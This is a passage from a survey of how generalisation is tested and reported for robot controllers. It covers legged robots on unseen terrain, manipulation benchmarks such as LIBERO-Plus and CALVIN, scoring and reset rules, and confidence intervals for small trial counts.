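When several robots share one network, a claim that a controller has seen only flat ground needs checking. In *GRoQ-LoCO*, PP, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) trained a single blind network to imitate recorded runs by expert controllers on several four-legged robots. Some recordings were of walking on flat ground and others of climbing stairs of up to 17 centimetres. The network receives no label for the robot it is driving.

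PP and colleagues repeated the training with five different divisions of the data, then tested six robots on eight-step staircases of increasing height. The table gives the tallest stairs each robot climbed, in centimetres, with the data from that robot in brackets.

| Robot | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Setting 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 | 17 (none) | 17 (flat) | 17 (flat) | 17 (stairs) | 21 (none) |
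| Aliengo | 21 (stairs) | 17 (none) | 21 (stairs) | 17 (none) | 25 (both) |
| Stoch3 | 29 (stairs) | 25 (flat) | 29 (stairs) | 17 (flat) | 29 (both) |
| B2 | 29 (flat) | 29 (stairs) | 29 (none) | 13 (none) | 29 (both) |
| B1 | 29 (none) | 29 (none) | 29 (none) | 17 (none) | 29 (none) |
| Stoch5 | 29 (none) | 21 (none) | 29 (none) | 17 (none) | 29 (none) |

In Setting 2, Stoch3 climbed 25-centimetre stairs, although its own training data covered only flat walking. PP and colleagues count this as a flat-only policy generalising to stairs, but the same network had also learned from B2's stair climbing, and none of the five settings used flat data alone. The experiment is good evidence that stair climbing can transfer from one body to another, but it doesn't test whether a controller trained only on flat ground can climb stairs.

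Including a robot's own data in training mattered less than which robot supplied the stair data. B2 climbed 29 centimetres whether training included its own flat data, its own stair data, both or neither. In Setting 4, however, the only stair data came from Go1, which weighs 12 kilograms, and no robot got beyond 17 centimetres. Setting 4 also used data from only two robots, so it had less variety in bodies. Each result is a pass or fail, so small differences between settings are unreliable, but the drop in Setting 4 affected nearly every robot.

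### Why some controllers cope and others don't

The most common explanation is that a controller handles states similar to those it visited in training. Heess and colleagues suggested a version of this, in which training in a narrow setting produces peculiar solutions that work only there. The slope tests of Crowley and colleagues support the explanation well. The blind controller trained on flat ground sped up as slopes steepened to about 27 degrees, then failed. Controllers with varied training began to brake at about 20 degrees, and the slope specialist at about 10. All of them contained the same flat-ground network, so the braking must have come from the later training. The controller of Lee and colleagues also learned to lift a trapped foot as high as 22.5 centimetres, compared with 12.9 in normal walking. A robot has little chance to practise this reaction on a bare floor.

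Practice in the right states isn't enough, though, since the multi-test Cassie had practised on bridges and still did badly. It isn't always necessary either, since the hexapods trained on flat ground did well on bumps. Six legs may make a robot so stable that gentle unevenness hardly takes it outside its normal range of states, but Schilling and colleagues did not test this.

Margolis and Agrawal argue instead that many ways of walking earn the same reward on a flat floor but work differently elsewhere, and that ordinary training keeps only one of them. Their platform test supports this. The four named gaits come from the same network given different instructions, so differences between networks can't explain the result. The gain was small in simulation. The larger effects, such as climbing real stairs with a high foot swing, come from demonstrations without counts of successes and failures.

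The reward probably affects which gait a controller learns. Schilling and colleagues expected the design with one network per leg to generalise better than the single network, as insects' decentralised control might suggest, but found no such advantage. They point out that they rewarded only speed, and that fast-moving animals are thought to rely less on sensory feedback. No experiment here varied the reward to test this.

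The parts of the ground a perceptive controller sees can matter as much as the terrain it trained on. Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Watch Your Step* by restricting the view of a G1 humanoid. A small network predicts the next two footholds from the robot's own motion, and the controller receives the height of the ground only in a 35-centimetre square around each. This gives it 102 numbers instead of the 693 in a full map. They compared this controller with five others, using five training runs per method and 1,000 episodes per terrain, and measured success as the distance covered divided by the distance commanded.

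On average, the controllers did almost as well on unseen terrain as on training terrain. The restricted controller fell from 84.6% to 83.1%, and the controller with the full map from 81.6% to 80.8%. The gap between them appeared in a corridor 1.3 metres wide, with tall walls that were absent from training. Where the corridor floor had only sparse footholds, the restricted controller covered 74.2% of the distance and the full-map controller 42.7%. The walls stood outside the commanded path, so they should have had little effect on where the controllers stepped.

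Two other controllers that received only part of the map, chosen by simpler rules, reached 36.0% and 42.5% on the same floors, so a smaller input was not the reason. A network modelled on AME-2 reached 71.7%.

Heyrman and colleagues changed the terrain input but kept the rewards and the rest of the controller the same, so this explanation is the best supported, at least for sparse ground. Hiding most of the map lowered performance on the corridor's stepped floors, where the restricted controller scored 85.6% and the full-map controller 93.8%.

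Zhang, Klemm and colleagues give further support for this explanation. Their earlier network chose where to attend using only the robot's own state, while AME-2 also uses a summary of the surrounding terrain. That addition accounted for the difference in their performance on mixed terrain. Their images also show AME-2's attention concentrated around upcoming contact points on both familiar and unseen terrain. The images fit the explanation, but they can't show that the attention caused the success.

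Finally, a controller may have each skill but fail when switching between them. Zhang, Klemm and colleagues saw most failures on unseen terrain during such transitions, but they did not run an experiment to isolate the cause. Poor visibility could produce the same pattern. When they switched off the robot's upper front camera, it struggled on the same two courses that require climbing a high obstacle after other manoeuvres.

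To test whether the transitions between pieces cause the failures, one could build two versions of a course from identical pieces, one with the pieces joined directly and one with several metres of flat ground between them. If the failures disappeared in the second version, the transitions would be the likely cause. Transitions cannot explain every failure, however, because Cassie faced one obstacle at a time after at least three metres of flat ground, and the controllers with varied training still did worse than the specialists on all four obstacles.

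## Held-out tests for manipulation and other contact-rich tasks

As with walking robots, researchers often train a robot arm in one simulated kitchen and test it there, with the same objects and camera. A high score is then weak evidence that the arm would work in another kitchen. Arms also do mostly contact-rich tasks, in which success depends on making and managing many contacts, and a heavier jar or a smoother table can change how a contact turns out.

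Most controllers in this section learn by imitation. People steer the arm through a task many times, and a network learns to produce similar commands from camera images and a written instruction. Researchers call large networks of this kind vision-language-action models. The usual score is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the arm completes the task.

### Testing in the training kitchen

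Jiang and colleagues' small model did well on the LIBERO benchmark without using the instructions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares LIBERO's test tasks with its training tasks. The instruction, objects, background and definition of success are the same in both. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see.

Zhou and colleagues then replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, and the arm grasped the soup when told to pick up the salad dressing. When they removed the bottle, the arm grasped at the empty spot where it usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm still fetched the salad dressing. The grasping errors are weaker evidence than they look, because a controller trained only on successful pickups has had no chance to learn to refuse.

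Moving the object is a fairer test, since the task stays possible. The models OpenVLA and π0 failed once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place. A newer model, π0.5, still succeeded sometimes at up to about 0.4 units. On one of the four task sets, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts with changed positions, while the other two never did. Zhou and colleagues report scores above 90% on the standard test, which did not reveal this difference.

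### What LIBERO was built to measure

LIBERO's designers had a different question in mind. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, set out to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and loses the data from earlier tasks as it goes. They wanted to know whether old tasks help with new ones and whether new tasks erase old ones. Their measure of how far the robot forgets task *k* can be written as

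$$F_k = s_k(k) - \frac{s_k(k+1)+\dots+s_k(K)}{K-k}$$

Here *s*ₖ(*n*) is the success rate on task *k* once the robot has learned the first *n* tasks, and *K* is the number of tasks. Forgetting on a task is the success rate just after the robot learns it minus the average of the success rates on it measured after each later task. The measure only works if the test repeats the original task, because in a new kitchen a lower score could come from the change of kitchen instead of from forgetting.

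This is a good defence of the benchmark, but it doesn't cover the way most people now use it, which is to train a model on a whole set of tasks at once and treat its success rate as a sign of general skill. Liu and colleagues' own results gave reason to doubt this. Their networks did no better with a description of the task, encoded by a pretrained language model, than with the task's number. Jiang and colleagues' model used the same shortcut three years later.

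### Changing one factor at a time

Three benchmarks test arms by changing the scene after training.

| What changes | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus | The Colosseum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object position | Yes | Yes | In every test, changed or not |
| Camera | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lighting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wording of the instruction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colour, texture or size of the objects | Yes | No | Yes |
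| Friction and weight | No | No | Yes |

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models trained on ordinary LIBERO scenes. The table gives the success rates of four of them, in per cent.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Outside camera moved | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm starts in another pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
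| Instruction reworded | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

The four models perform nearly equally in unchanged scenes, but their performance differs widely when the scene changes. A wrist camera helps a great deal because its close-up view changes little when the outside camera moves.

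A controller can also pass a one-factor test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. When Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell by only 16 points, because the model mostly ignored the instructions. On one task set, its success rate hardly changed when they deleted the instructions altogether. When they named a different object in the scene as the target, the model usually fetched the original one, and its success rate fell almost to zero.

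Fei and colleagues moved the camera up to twice as far away, or swung it round the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. To check that the tasks were still possible after such severe changes, they trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings from varied scenes. It succeeded in 92.8% of the tests with a moved camera, compared with 55.6% for a version trained on ordinary scenes. This shows that the tasks are possible, but it is weak evidence that the model can handle new viewpoints, because the camera angles in training were only 5 degrees away from those in the test. The retrained model succeeded in only 30.3% of the tests that changed the arm's starting pose, which the new recordings did not vary.

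Newer models do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus against 98.2% on the original tasks, and 96.2% when the arm starts in another pose. The collapses seen in 2025 are therefore no longer typical of the best models, but performance still drops by about ten points, and *ΔWAM* lists changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects as unsolved. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), another robustness benchmark, scores each model by how much its performance changes from clean scenes.

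*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used a different simulator, 20 tasks and 14 factors. Changing a single factor typically cut the success rates of the five controllers tested by 30 to 50%. Two of them, PerAct and RVT, combine several camera images into a three-dimensional picture of the scene, and moving the cameras barely affected them. Clutter and colour changes affected them more. The most harmful factor thus depends on how a controller processes its input, so an evaluator who tests only one factor may pick one that the controller handles well.

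### Changing several factors together

A new kitchen differs from the training kitchen in many ways at once. Tests that change one factor at a time show where a controller is weak, but adding or multiplying their results can overestimate how well it will perform in the new kitchen.

Suppose that OpenVLA-OFT has to work in a room with another background and another camera position. Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials of each change separately and 2,000 of both together. With a new background, the model succeeded in 85.75% of trials, and with a moved camera in 57.3%. In unchanged scenes, it had succeeded in 97.1% of trials in their main test. If the two changes acted independently, the new background would remove the same share of successes whatever the camera did, and the expected success rate with both would be

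$$0.971 \times \frac{0.8575}{0.971} \times \frac{0.573}{0.971} \approx 0.506$$

The measured rate was 37.7%, about 13 points lower. This may be because the model had been using a familiar background to orient itself when the camera moved.

The same calculation gives too high a forecast for all 15 pairs of factors that Fei and colleagues tested, and they found a statistically significant interaction in 12 of them. The interaction between background and lighting was not significant, with 67.1% measured against 72.5% expected.

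Testing every combination of factors soon requires too many tests. Seven factors give seven single tests, 21 pairs and 127 combinations in all. A smaller plan is to test each factor alone, then all of them together, and to test pairs only if the combined result is much worse than expected from the single tests.

Pumacay and colleagues ran the test with everything changed at once, and the success rates of all their models fell by at least 75%. PerAct succeeded in 34.5% of attempts in unchanged scenes and 6.4% with all the changes. A specialist copy of PerAct, trained with all the changes, reached 27.5% in the changed scenes, so the drop can be split as it was for the six-legged robots. Of the 28-point drop, 7 points reflect harder scenes and 21 reflect a failure to generalise, roughly the reverse of the split Schilling and colleagues found on bumpy ground. These figures are rough because they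 come from one training run per condition.

### Holding out a whole environment

Developers can also keep test scenes separate from the start. Many instead hold back some of the recordings at random, but these still show the objects, instructions and rooms that the model trained on. Fei and colleagues report that the developers of one model, WorldVLA, trained it on 90% of the successful LIBERO recordings and kept 10% for validation. WorldVLA succeeded in 79.1% of ordinary LIBERO tests and 0.3% of those with a moved camera.

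*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) includes a test that holds out an entire environment. It has four versions of a desk, labelled A to D, each with a drawer, a sliding door, a light switch, a button and three coloured blocks. The textures and the positions of the door, drawer, switch and button differ between versions. A controller can train in D alone, in all four versions, or in only A, B and C, and is then tested in D. The wording of the test instructions is new in all three cases.

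Mees and colleagues ran a standard imitation learner through 34 tasks, with ten attempts at each.

| Sensors | Trained in D | Trained in A, B, C and D | Trained in A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside camera | 53.9% | 35.6% | 38.6% |
| Outside and gripper cameras | 51.8% | 49.7% | 38.0% |
| Outside camera and touch | 54.2% | 47.9% | 43.7% |

In the first row, the success rate fell by 15 points in the unseen environment. But the controller trained in all four environments, including D, did no better, so the unfamiliar desk can't explain the loss. Mixing several environments made learning harder, as practising several obstacles did for Cassie in Crowley and colleagues' work. In the second row, mixing environments barely lowered the success rate and most of the loss came from the new desk, a difference visible only with the middle column.

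CALVIN's harder test gives the robot five instructions in a row and ends the chain at the first failure. The score is the average number completed, from 0 to 5. Each chain starts with the arm in a neutral pose, whereas each single-task test starts with the arm where a person's demonstration started, which can reveal the task. The outside-camera controller trained in A, B and C succeeded in 38.6% of single tasks but completed the first task in only 20.2% of chains, though the chains also contain a different mixture of tasks.

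Results from the three splits are easy to confuse. *EquiVLA* (2026) trains in all four environments, tests in D and calls D "held-out". Its model averages 4.03 tasks per chain. *CounterAlign* (2026) also reports 4.03 in D, but trains only in A, B and C, so only its result is evidence about an unseen environment. Scores can be much higher when D is part of the training. An older method, HULC, averages 3.07 tasks in *EquiVLA*'s comparison, which includes D in training, but 0.67 in *DreamFormer* (Kotb, Weber and colleagues, 2026), where D is new. *DreamFormer*'s own model averages 2.52 tasks within a single environment and 1.30 in an unseen one. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) avoids the confusion by stating that its test within D does not follow the leaderboard's protocol.

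Controllers can do well in the unseen environment of the strict split. In *CounterAlign*, ordinary imitation learning without the new method reached 3.93, which the paper attributes to CALVIN's more varied data, with about 41,800 recorded steps per task compared with 6,800 in LIBERO. *IGRD* (2026) reports 4.02 with a single outside camera. However, the desk, the robot and the outside camera are in the same place in all four versions of the environment, so a high CALVIN score is no evidence that a controller would cope with a moved camera, the change that cut UniVLA's success from 95.2% to 4.3%.

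### Friction, weight and the order of contacts

Most of the changes so far affect what the robot sees, but contact adds differences that a camera may miss. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass, friction and state of contact uncertain. A full carton and an empty one look the same but need different grips. The robot may have to push or lift an object to find out how it responds, and a controller that has handled only one weight has had little reason to learn this.

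Stiffness matters too, because a grip that holds a ceramic cup can crush a paper one. Simulators only approximate these properties, usually describing the friction between two surfaces with a few fixed numbers and calculating contact forces by a simplified rule. A controller can come to depend on that rule, as Raffin and colleagues' fast walker did on motors that responded instantly.

The order of contacts can also decide the outcome. Mees and colleagues exclude impossible chains, such as closing the drawer and then placing a block in it. Zhou and colleagues found a model that could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when one instruction asked for both, which a test made only of single tasks would have missed.

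Of the three benchmarks that change scenes after training, only the Colosseum varies friction and weight, and none varies stiffness. Its friction coefficient ranges from 0.75 to 1.0, which leaves out slippery surfaces. RVT handled the physical changes better than PerAct. The other models could not do the affected tasks even in unchanged scenes, so their results don't show how much the physical changes hurt performance.

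Pumacay and colleagues also compared simulation with a real arm on four tasks, and changes to the scene had fairly similar effects in both (R² = 0.614, where 1 would be a perfect match). The changes they describe making to the real scenes were to colour, texture, size, lighting, clutter and camera position. This supports using a simulator to test a controller's vision, but it doesn't show that simulated changes in friction or weight predict what happens on hardware. Evaluators could easily check that by filling the same container to different levels or covering a table with different materials.

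### Contact targets for a walking robot

Some tasks combine walking with deliberate contact, and a controller can take the contacts as its commands. *GeCCo* (Atanassov, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a controller for the four-legged ANYmal-D to put each foot within 10 centimetres of a target point and keep it there for a set time. A separate, simple planner chooses the points. In training, it drew them at random around several gaits, on slopes, stairs and rough ground.

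Atanassov and colleagues then tested the controller zero-shot in simulation on a beam 30 centimetres wide and on stepping stones 35 centimetres wide with 20-centimetre gaps. Over 1,500 trials per terrain, it crossed them about as reliably as it climbed stairs. A baseline trained on the same terrains to follow a commanded speed failed entirely.

A second baseline complicates the apparently large difference in generalisation. It had trained on stepping stones and beams, yet it managed only about 18% on easy stones, 80 centimetres wide with 5-centimetre gaps, and failed on the harder stones and the beam. The ordinary method could not learn this terrain with the training it received, so unseen terrain only partly explains the first baseline's failure. Zhang, Klemm and colleagues trained a controller without foot targets to cross such terrain, which suggests that a stronger baseline was possible.

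The new controller's success is also easy to explain, because the planner uses a map of the ground to place every target on a solid surface, away from the edges. On stepping stones, the controller therefore receives a list of foot targets much like those in training. Atanassov and colleagues tested a version that also received the heights of the surrounding ground, and it failed on the stones and the beam, probably because those heights were unlike anything in training. Heyrman and colleagues' humanoid similarly did better on sparse footholds when it saw less of the terrain.

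On the real robot, the same controller pressed a button with a foot, flipped a box and pushed a barrel while walking. In manipulation training it only had to move a foot to points in space, and Atanassov and colleagues count the barrel as outside the training conditions. They report no success rates for these tasks, and an operator or a fixed plan supplied the targets for the box and the barrel. Showing how far the controller's ability to push barrels extends would take repeated trials with barrels of several weights, on floors with different friction.

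## Scoring and reporting: how test rules change the reported robustness

Two evaluators can run the same controller on the same terrains and publish different robustness figures, because each has to decide what counts as success, when a run ends, how fast the robot should go and how to combine results from different terrains. Published tests differ on all of these points.

### What counts as success

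Average return combines speed with time spent upright, so a lower return on rough ground can mean the robot fell or only slowed down. A success rate separates these cases if the evaluator defines success.

The tilt allowed before a run counts as a failure varies by a factor of about two. *RL-augmented Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bipedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* sets the limit at 30 degrees, while *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) sets it at about 57 degrees. A robot that tilts to 40 degrees and recovers would fail under the lower limit but could pass under the higher one. *HC2Robot* (2026), a study of humanoids on obstacle courses, also counts illegal contact by any part other than a foot as a failure. A robot that steadies itself with a hand could fail under that rule without falling.

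Survival is a weak criterion by itself because a robot can avoid falling by standing still. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) reports survival and success separately, and success requires an average speed within 15% of the command. To pass, the fly-inspired humanoid has to stay up for 12 seconds and cover at least 70% of the commanded distance. For robot arms, Gao and colleagues distinguish a 90% success rate with retries from 90% on the first attempt.

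Different measures can also favour different controllers. Heyrman and colleagues built a second version of their humanoid controller, with an extra network to process the patches of ground it sees. On unseen terrain, this version fell in 4.0% of episodes and covered 81.1% of the commanded distance, while the version they preferred fell in 5.2% and covered 83.1%. Someone who mainly wants to avoid falls might reasonably choose the version with the extra network.

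### When a run ends

A fall usually ends the run, which affects every other average. For example, a robot might run at 3 metres per second for the first two seconds of a 20-second episode and then fall. Its average speed is 3 metres per second up to the fall and 0.3 over the whole episode.

*Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) computes energy use and stability only for robots that finish the 10-metre terrain. If the clumsiest robots fall, their runs are left out of the averages, so a controller that fails often can look efficient. Evaluators can guard against this by reporting the number of runs behind each average, or by also counting the time after a fall as zero progress.

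### Speed, difficulty and the mix of terrains

A robot that can cross rubble at a slow walk may fall on it at a run. *PGTT* (2025), which trains four-legged robots on stairs and obstacles, scales its test speeds to 70% of the training maximum, so its results don't cover the fastest training commands. The study with separate survival and success rates tests nine speeds from 0.3 to 2.1 metres per second. But the 15% rule allows an error of only 0.045 metres per second at the slowest command and 0.315 at the fastest, so it is stricter at low speed.

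The range of difficulty tested also changes the score. A controller that climbs every stair up to 20 centimetres high and none above would score 75% if the test heights were spread evenly from 5 to 25 centimetres, but 50% if they ranged from 15 to 25. *TACT-ful* (2026), a study of humanoids carrying loads, reports an overall success rate and a separate one for steps between 22 and 28 centimetres. A full sweep, like the 101 levels Cassie faced, shows where failures begin.

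Averaging over terrains can hide a weakness on one of them. The table gives the percentage of the commanded distance that three of Heyrman and colleagues' controllers covered.

| Controller's view of the ground | Mean of five unseen terrains | Gaps | Pallets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches around the next two footholds | 83.1 | 77.7 | 81.0 |
| Full map | 80.8 | 70.5 | 73.2 |
| Full map, with a network modelled on AME-2 | 83.6 | 69.8 | 87.1 |

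The network modelled on AME-2 has the best mean score but the worst score on gaps. For a robot that will meet gaps, the worst-terrain score is a better guide than the mean. However, it is noisier because it is based on fewer runs, and it tends to fall as the evaluator adds terrains. Reporting the score for every terrain avoids having to choose between the two.

### Maps that only a simulator can supply

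A simulator can provide the exact height of every point on the ground, but a real robot has to estimate it. In the fly-inspired study, the reference controller receives 187 exact terrain heights and the fly-inspired one receives no terrain information. The study presents the reference only as context, since the height data alone could explain a difference between the two controllers' scores.

Heyrman and colleagues train with imperfect maps, adding errors of up to 10 centimetres to each height and shifting the patches by up to 5 centimetres. On the real robot, *LoComposition* builds its map from a laser scanner while a motion-capture system supplies the robot's position. This removes the position drift that a robot outside the laboratory would have to handle. An evaluator can measure how much a controller relies on a good map by running the same test with an exact map and a degraded one and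 reporting both scores.

### Rules that act during training

Many of the same rules also apply during training, where they change the controller itself. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) examined them one at a time on standard bodies such as Hopper and Walker2D, using the TD3 algorithm, the PyBullet simulator and ten runs per experiment.

In one experiment, Walker2D controllers were trained with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 points per step for staying up, then all scored without the bonus for a fair comparison. The default of 1 worked best by a wide margin. With no bonus the walker learned to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it learned to balance on the spot.

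The time limit has a less obvious effect. TD3 learns from a running estimate of future reward, and its target for each step is

$$y = r + \gamma\, I\, Q(s')$$

Here *r* is the reward for the step, *Q*(*s*′) is the estimated reward still to come from the next state, *γ* is a discount slightly below 1, and *I* is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 otherwise. Setting *I* to 0 makes sense after a fall, but less so when the time limit ends the episode at step 1,000 and the robot could have kept walking. When Reda and colleagues kept *I* at 1 for time-outs, returns improved significantly, especially for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more often.

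The rate at which the controller issues commands also affected the score, and the best rate differed between bodies. Starting poses had a large effect. The score of a walker trained from the default starts fell from 2,459 points to 10 under the widest range of starting poses. The experiments cover simple bodies and a single algorithm, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to modern robots. They do show that a score can't be reproduced from the names of the task and algorithm alone.

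### A fall rule that reorders 100 bodies

In *Reset Dependence Is Embodied*, Qiu, Yang and Cygan (2026) studied how a fall rule affects the choice of a body. They took 100 bodies evolved with Gupta and colleagues' method on flat ground, on varied terrain, or on varied terrain with a box to push, and trained new controllers for all of them to walk forward on flat ground.

The only planned difference was the reset rule, which ends a training episode when the torso drops too low and puts the robot back in its starting pose. The limit was 20% or 50% of the torso's starting height, or there was no limit. Three random seeds per body and rule gave 900 controllers. The same evaluator, which ended episodes at the 20% limit, scored them all. The table shows the average reward per step, which is close to forward speed in metres per second.

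| Where the bodies evolved | Bodies | Trained with 20% limit | Trained with 50% limit | Trained with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 41 | 2.43 | 1.84 | 1.45 |
| Varied terrain | 37 | 2.30 | 1.47 | 2.00 |
| Varied terrain with a box | 22 | 2.65 | 2.32 | 2.09 |

Flat-ground bodies did better than those from varied terrain with the 20% limit but clearly worse without it. When the resets were removed, the average flat-ground body lost 45% of its reward, compared with 16% for the average body from varied terrain.

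Qiu and colleagues then compared the full rankings under the 50% limit and no limit, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.21, whereas changing only the random seeds would have given about 0.89. The five best bodies under the 20% limit, once trained under the 50% limit, earned only 49% as much as the five best bodies under the 50% limit.

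Choosing each body by its worst result across the three rules kept at least 91% of the reward of each rule's best bodies. Averaged across seeds not used in the choice, it kept more than 80%. The method works for rules already tested, but a planned check did not support using it to predict performance under a new rule.

When Qiu and colleagues scored the same controllers again without a fall limit in the test, the loss shrank from 45% to 36% for flat-ground bodies and from 16% to 5% for varied-terrain bodies. Flat-ground bodies lost more with or without the limit.

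The 20% height limit could never detect a fall for the 28 shortest bodies, because it was below the height of a torso resting on the floor. The torso is a ball of radius 10 centimetres. For 11 bodies, possibly including some of those 28, the 50% limit ended the test episode almost at once. Removing either group left the rank correlation at about 0.25. The lower limit for Gymnasium's Ant is also too low. It is 0.2 metres and the torso has a radius of 0.25 metres, so an Ant lying on its belly still gets the point per step for staying up.

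Qiu and colleagues suggest that flat-ground bodies cope badly with the odd positions that follow a fall because they evolved for speed on predictable surfaces. The results fit this explanation but do not test it separately. The three groups also kept the same order with a second algorithm, SAC, when the 50% limit was compared with no limit on 24 of the bodies. A rule that ended the episode when the torso touched the ground affected the bodies in a largely different way, so the finding may not apply to every fall rule.

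### What five trials can establish

*LoComposition* tested two controllers for the four-legged robot Go2. Both received a terrain map and had limits on motor use, and one was also penalised for energy use during training. In simulation, the controller trained without the penalty looked more capable, reaching an average terrain level of 3.72 compared with 3.11 for the other. The terrain level records how far a robot has advanced through the training terrains, and *LoComposition* treats it as an internal measure of progress.

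On the real robot, each controller had five runs per course, and any help from a person counted as a failure. To judge such small counts, one needs the range of true success rates that could plausibly have produced them. The Wilson interval gives such a range:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of trials, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For four successes in five trials, the numerator is 1.184 ± 0.520 and the denominator is 1.768, which gives an interval of 38% to 96%. The more familiar interval, *p̂* plus or minus *z* standard errors, has zero width when every trial succeeds or every trial fails, as *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out. For five successes in five trials, it would run from 100% to 100%.

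| Course | Without energy penalty | With energy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 5/5 (57–100%) | 5/5 (57–100%) |
| Steps of 10 and 20 cm, then a ramp down | 0/5 (0–43%) | 4/5 (38–96%) |
| Ramp up, then a 10 cm platform | 3/5 (23–88%) | 5/5 (57–100%) |

A robot that succeeds in all five flat-ground runs could still have a true failure rate of 40%. With a true success rate of 80%, it would complete all five runs about a third of the time. The flat-ground runs also could not distinguish two controllers that behaved very differently on the steps.

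The result on the steps is stronger evidence, even though the two intervals overlap slightly. Comparing separate intervals does not test the difference between two controllers, as *UniW(A)M* (2026) notes. If the controllers were equally good and four of the ten runs succeeded, all four successes would go to the same controller by chance in 10 of the 210 possible arrangements, or about 5%. Five trials per controller were just enough to detect a very large difference. On the ramp and platform, both failures would go to one controller by chance in 20 of 45 arrangements, or 44%, so that result is weak evidence.

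More trials narrow the confidence interval slowly. The table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives an interval of 72% to 100% for ten successes in ten trials. When every trial succeeds, the lower end is *n*/(*n* + *z*²), so it takes 35 successes in a row to exceed 90%. Detecting a small difference between controllers takes far more trials. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one at the usual 5% threshold, each controller needs about 356 trials.

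The formula assumes that the trials are independent and share one success rate. *LoComposition* started every run from the same point at the same commanded speed, so its intervals describe only that course and start, not other staircases. *TTT-Parkour* (2026) also ran five trials per real condition, compared with 1,000 per evaluation seed in simulation. It varied the starting position but warns that this does not establish generalisation to altered terrain. Five runs of one trained network also do not show whether a second training run would produce an equally good network.

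*LoComposition* also investigated why the controller without the energy penalty failed after doing best in simulation. This controller spent 22 to 26% of its time with no foot on the ground, which left little margin for late commands. Adding a 20-millisecond delay in simulation raised its speed error from 0.17 to 0.47 metres per second, while the error of the controller with the penalty rose only from 0.19 to 0.26.

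### Keeping the test terrains out of the choices

A narrow confidence interval does not correct the bias that comes from using test scores to choose which version of a controller to report. Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints, or copies of the network from different points in training, and each has a true success rate of 60%. The developer runs each one 20 times on the test terrain and publishes the best score. On average, that score will be about 76% rather than 60%. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) lists this bias among the things its Wilson intervals do not account for.

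Tuning the reward on the test terrains inflates the score in the same way. To avoid this, the developer makes every choice on a third group of environments, the validation set, and then runs the final controller once on test terrains that were not used for any decision.

*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used this three-way split of training, validation and test worlds. The controllers trained in a single world with default physics. A search algorithm adjusted the reward based on their scores in 25 validation worlds, where two physical settings, such as friction or mass, ranged from 0.1 to 3 times their normal values. The final scores came from 100 other worlds drawn from the same range.

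On Hopper, the average test return was 622 with ordinary training, 1,674 with a tuned reward, and 1,260 with training directly on the default world and all 25 validation worlds. On HalfCheetah, the figures were 2,563, 3,992 and 4,956 in the same order, so tuning the reward beat training on the validation worlds only on Hopper.

The separate test worlds make these scores credible, but the cause of the gain is less certain. The search trained 60 candidates in each of up to 100 rounds and kept the best one each time. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from picking good controllers out of many rather than from the reward. Running the same search with a fixed reward would measure the effect of this selection.

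A validation set should also differ from the training set in the same way the test does. If the test contains new types of terrain, the validation set needs types found in neither training nor the test. For robot arms, validation should consist of actual runs of the controller. Gao and colleagues describe a comparison of six checkpoints in which the error in predicting recorded commands correlated only weakly with real success (0.31), while success in a visually matched simulator correlated strongly with it (0.92).

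### The minimum report

A claim that a controller generalises needs seven pieces of information. The table lists them beside the claim by Heyrman and colleagues that their restricted view of the ground works better than a full map on sparse footholds, between walls and on unseen terrain.

| Item | What to state | Heyrman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training range | Every terrain type, with its smallest and largest dimensions | Mostly given: for example, stairs of 10 to 25 cm, and stepping stones with gaps of 10 to 20 cm |
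| Test conditions | Terrain, speed and success rule, and what is new about them | Five unseen terrains with most dimensions, random speeds and a clear success rule |
| Specialist score | Result of a controller trained on the test terrain | None |
| Trials | Number of runs, starting states and trained networks | Five training runs per method and 1,000 episodes per terrain in simulation; no counts for the real robot |
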